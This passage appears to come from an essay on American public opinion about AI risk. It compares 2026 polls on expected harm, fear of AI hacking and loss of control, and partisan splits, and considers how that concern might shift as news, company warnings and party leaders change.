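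In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 53% did when Quinnipiac repeated the question in September. That is no real change, but few people would have expected a break-in at a technology company to affect their daily lives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern, based on a survey of September 18 to 21. Roser distrusts YouGov's method of sampling from people who sign up to take surveys, but the method would not by itself explain a change from one YouGov poll to the next. The incidents may have made people more worried about AI in general without changing what they expected from it in their own lives.

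In October, after the incidents, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk ABC News reported from the poll. Nobody asked the identical question in the spring, so it is uncertain how much the incidents affected this figure.

### What would happen to this concern later

Two-thirds of people agree that the consequences of AI might become impossible to control. This is strong evidence against the claim that no grievance would form because people cannot imagine losing control to AI. The idea is already familiar to people in both parties, most of whom want the government to act on it. Anyone who later noticed that no one at the bank could reverse a refusal would already know of a possible explanation. Concern also outweighed excitement in 2021, before AI developers' warnings became regular news, so those warnings cannot be the only source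 of concern.

But Americans gave these answers under unusually favorable conditions. Journalists still wrote most of the news, and few people relied on chatbots for it. In AP-NORC's survey, only 21% had used AI or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or issue in the election. Even leaders of AI companies were publicly calling for slower development. People had also lost little control so far, so they were judging something that might happen rather than something they had grown used to.

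Each of those conditions could change. Companies might stop issuing warnings once the warnings began to drive customers away, more people might get their news from AI assistants, and automated courts might come to seem normal.

Party leaders could have an effect sooner. President Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax, and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too quickly, compared with 76% of Democrats. In the October poll, 51% of Republicans said AI was good for society, while 63% of Democrats said it was bad, a split that Zaller's account predicts. Similar shares of both parties still want the government to keep AI under human control. That agreement may end once people have to say which AI systems are out of control and whose political allies run them.
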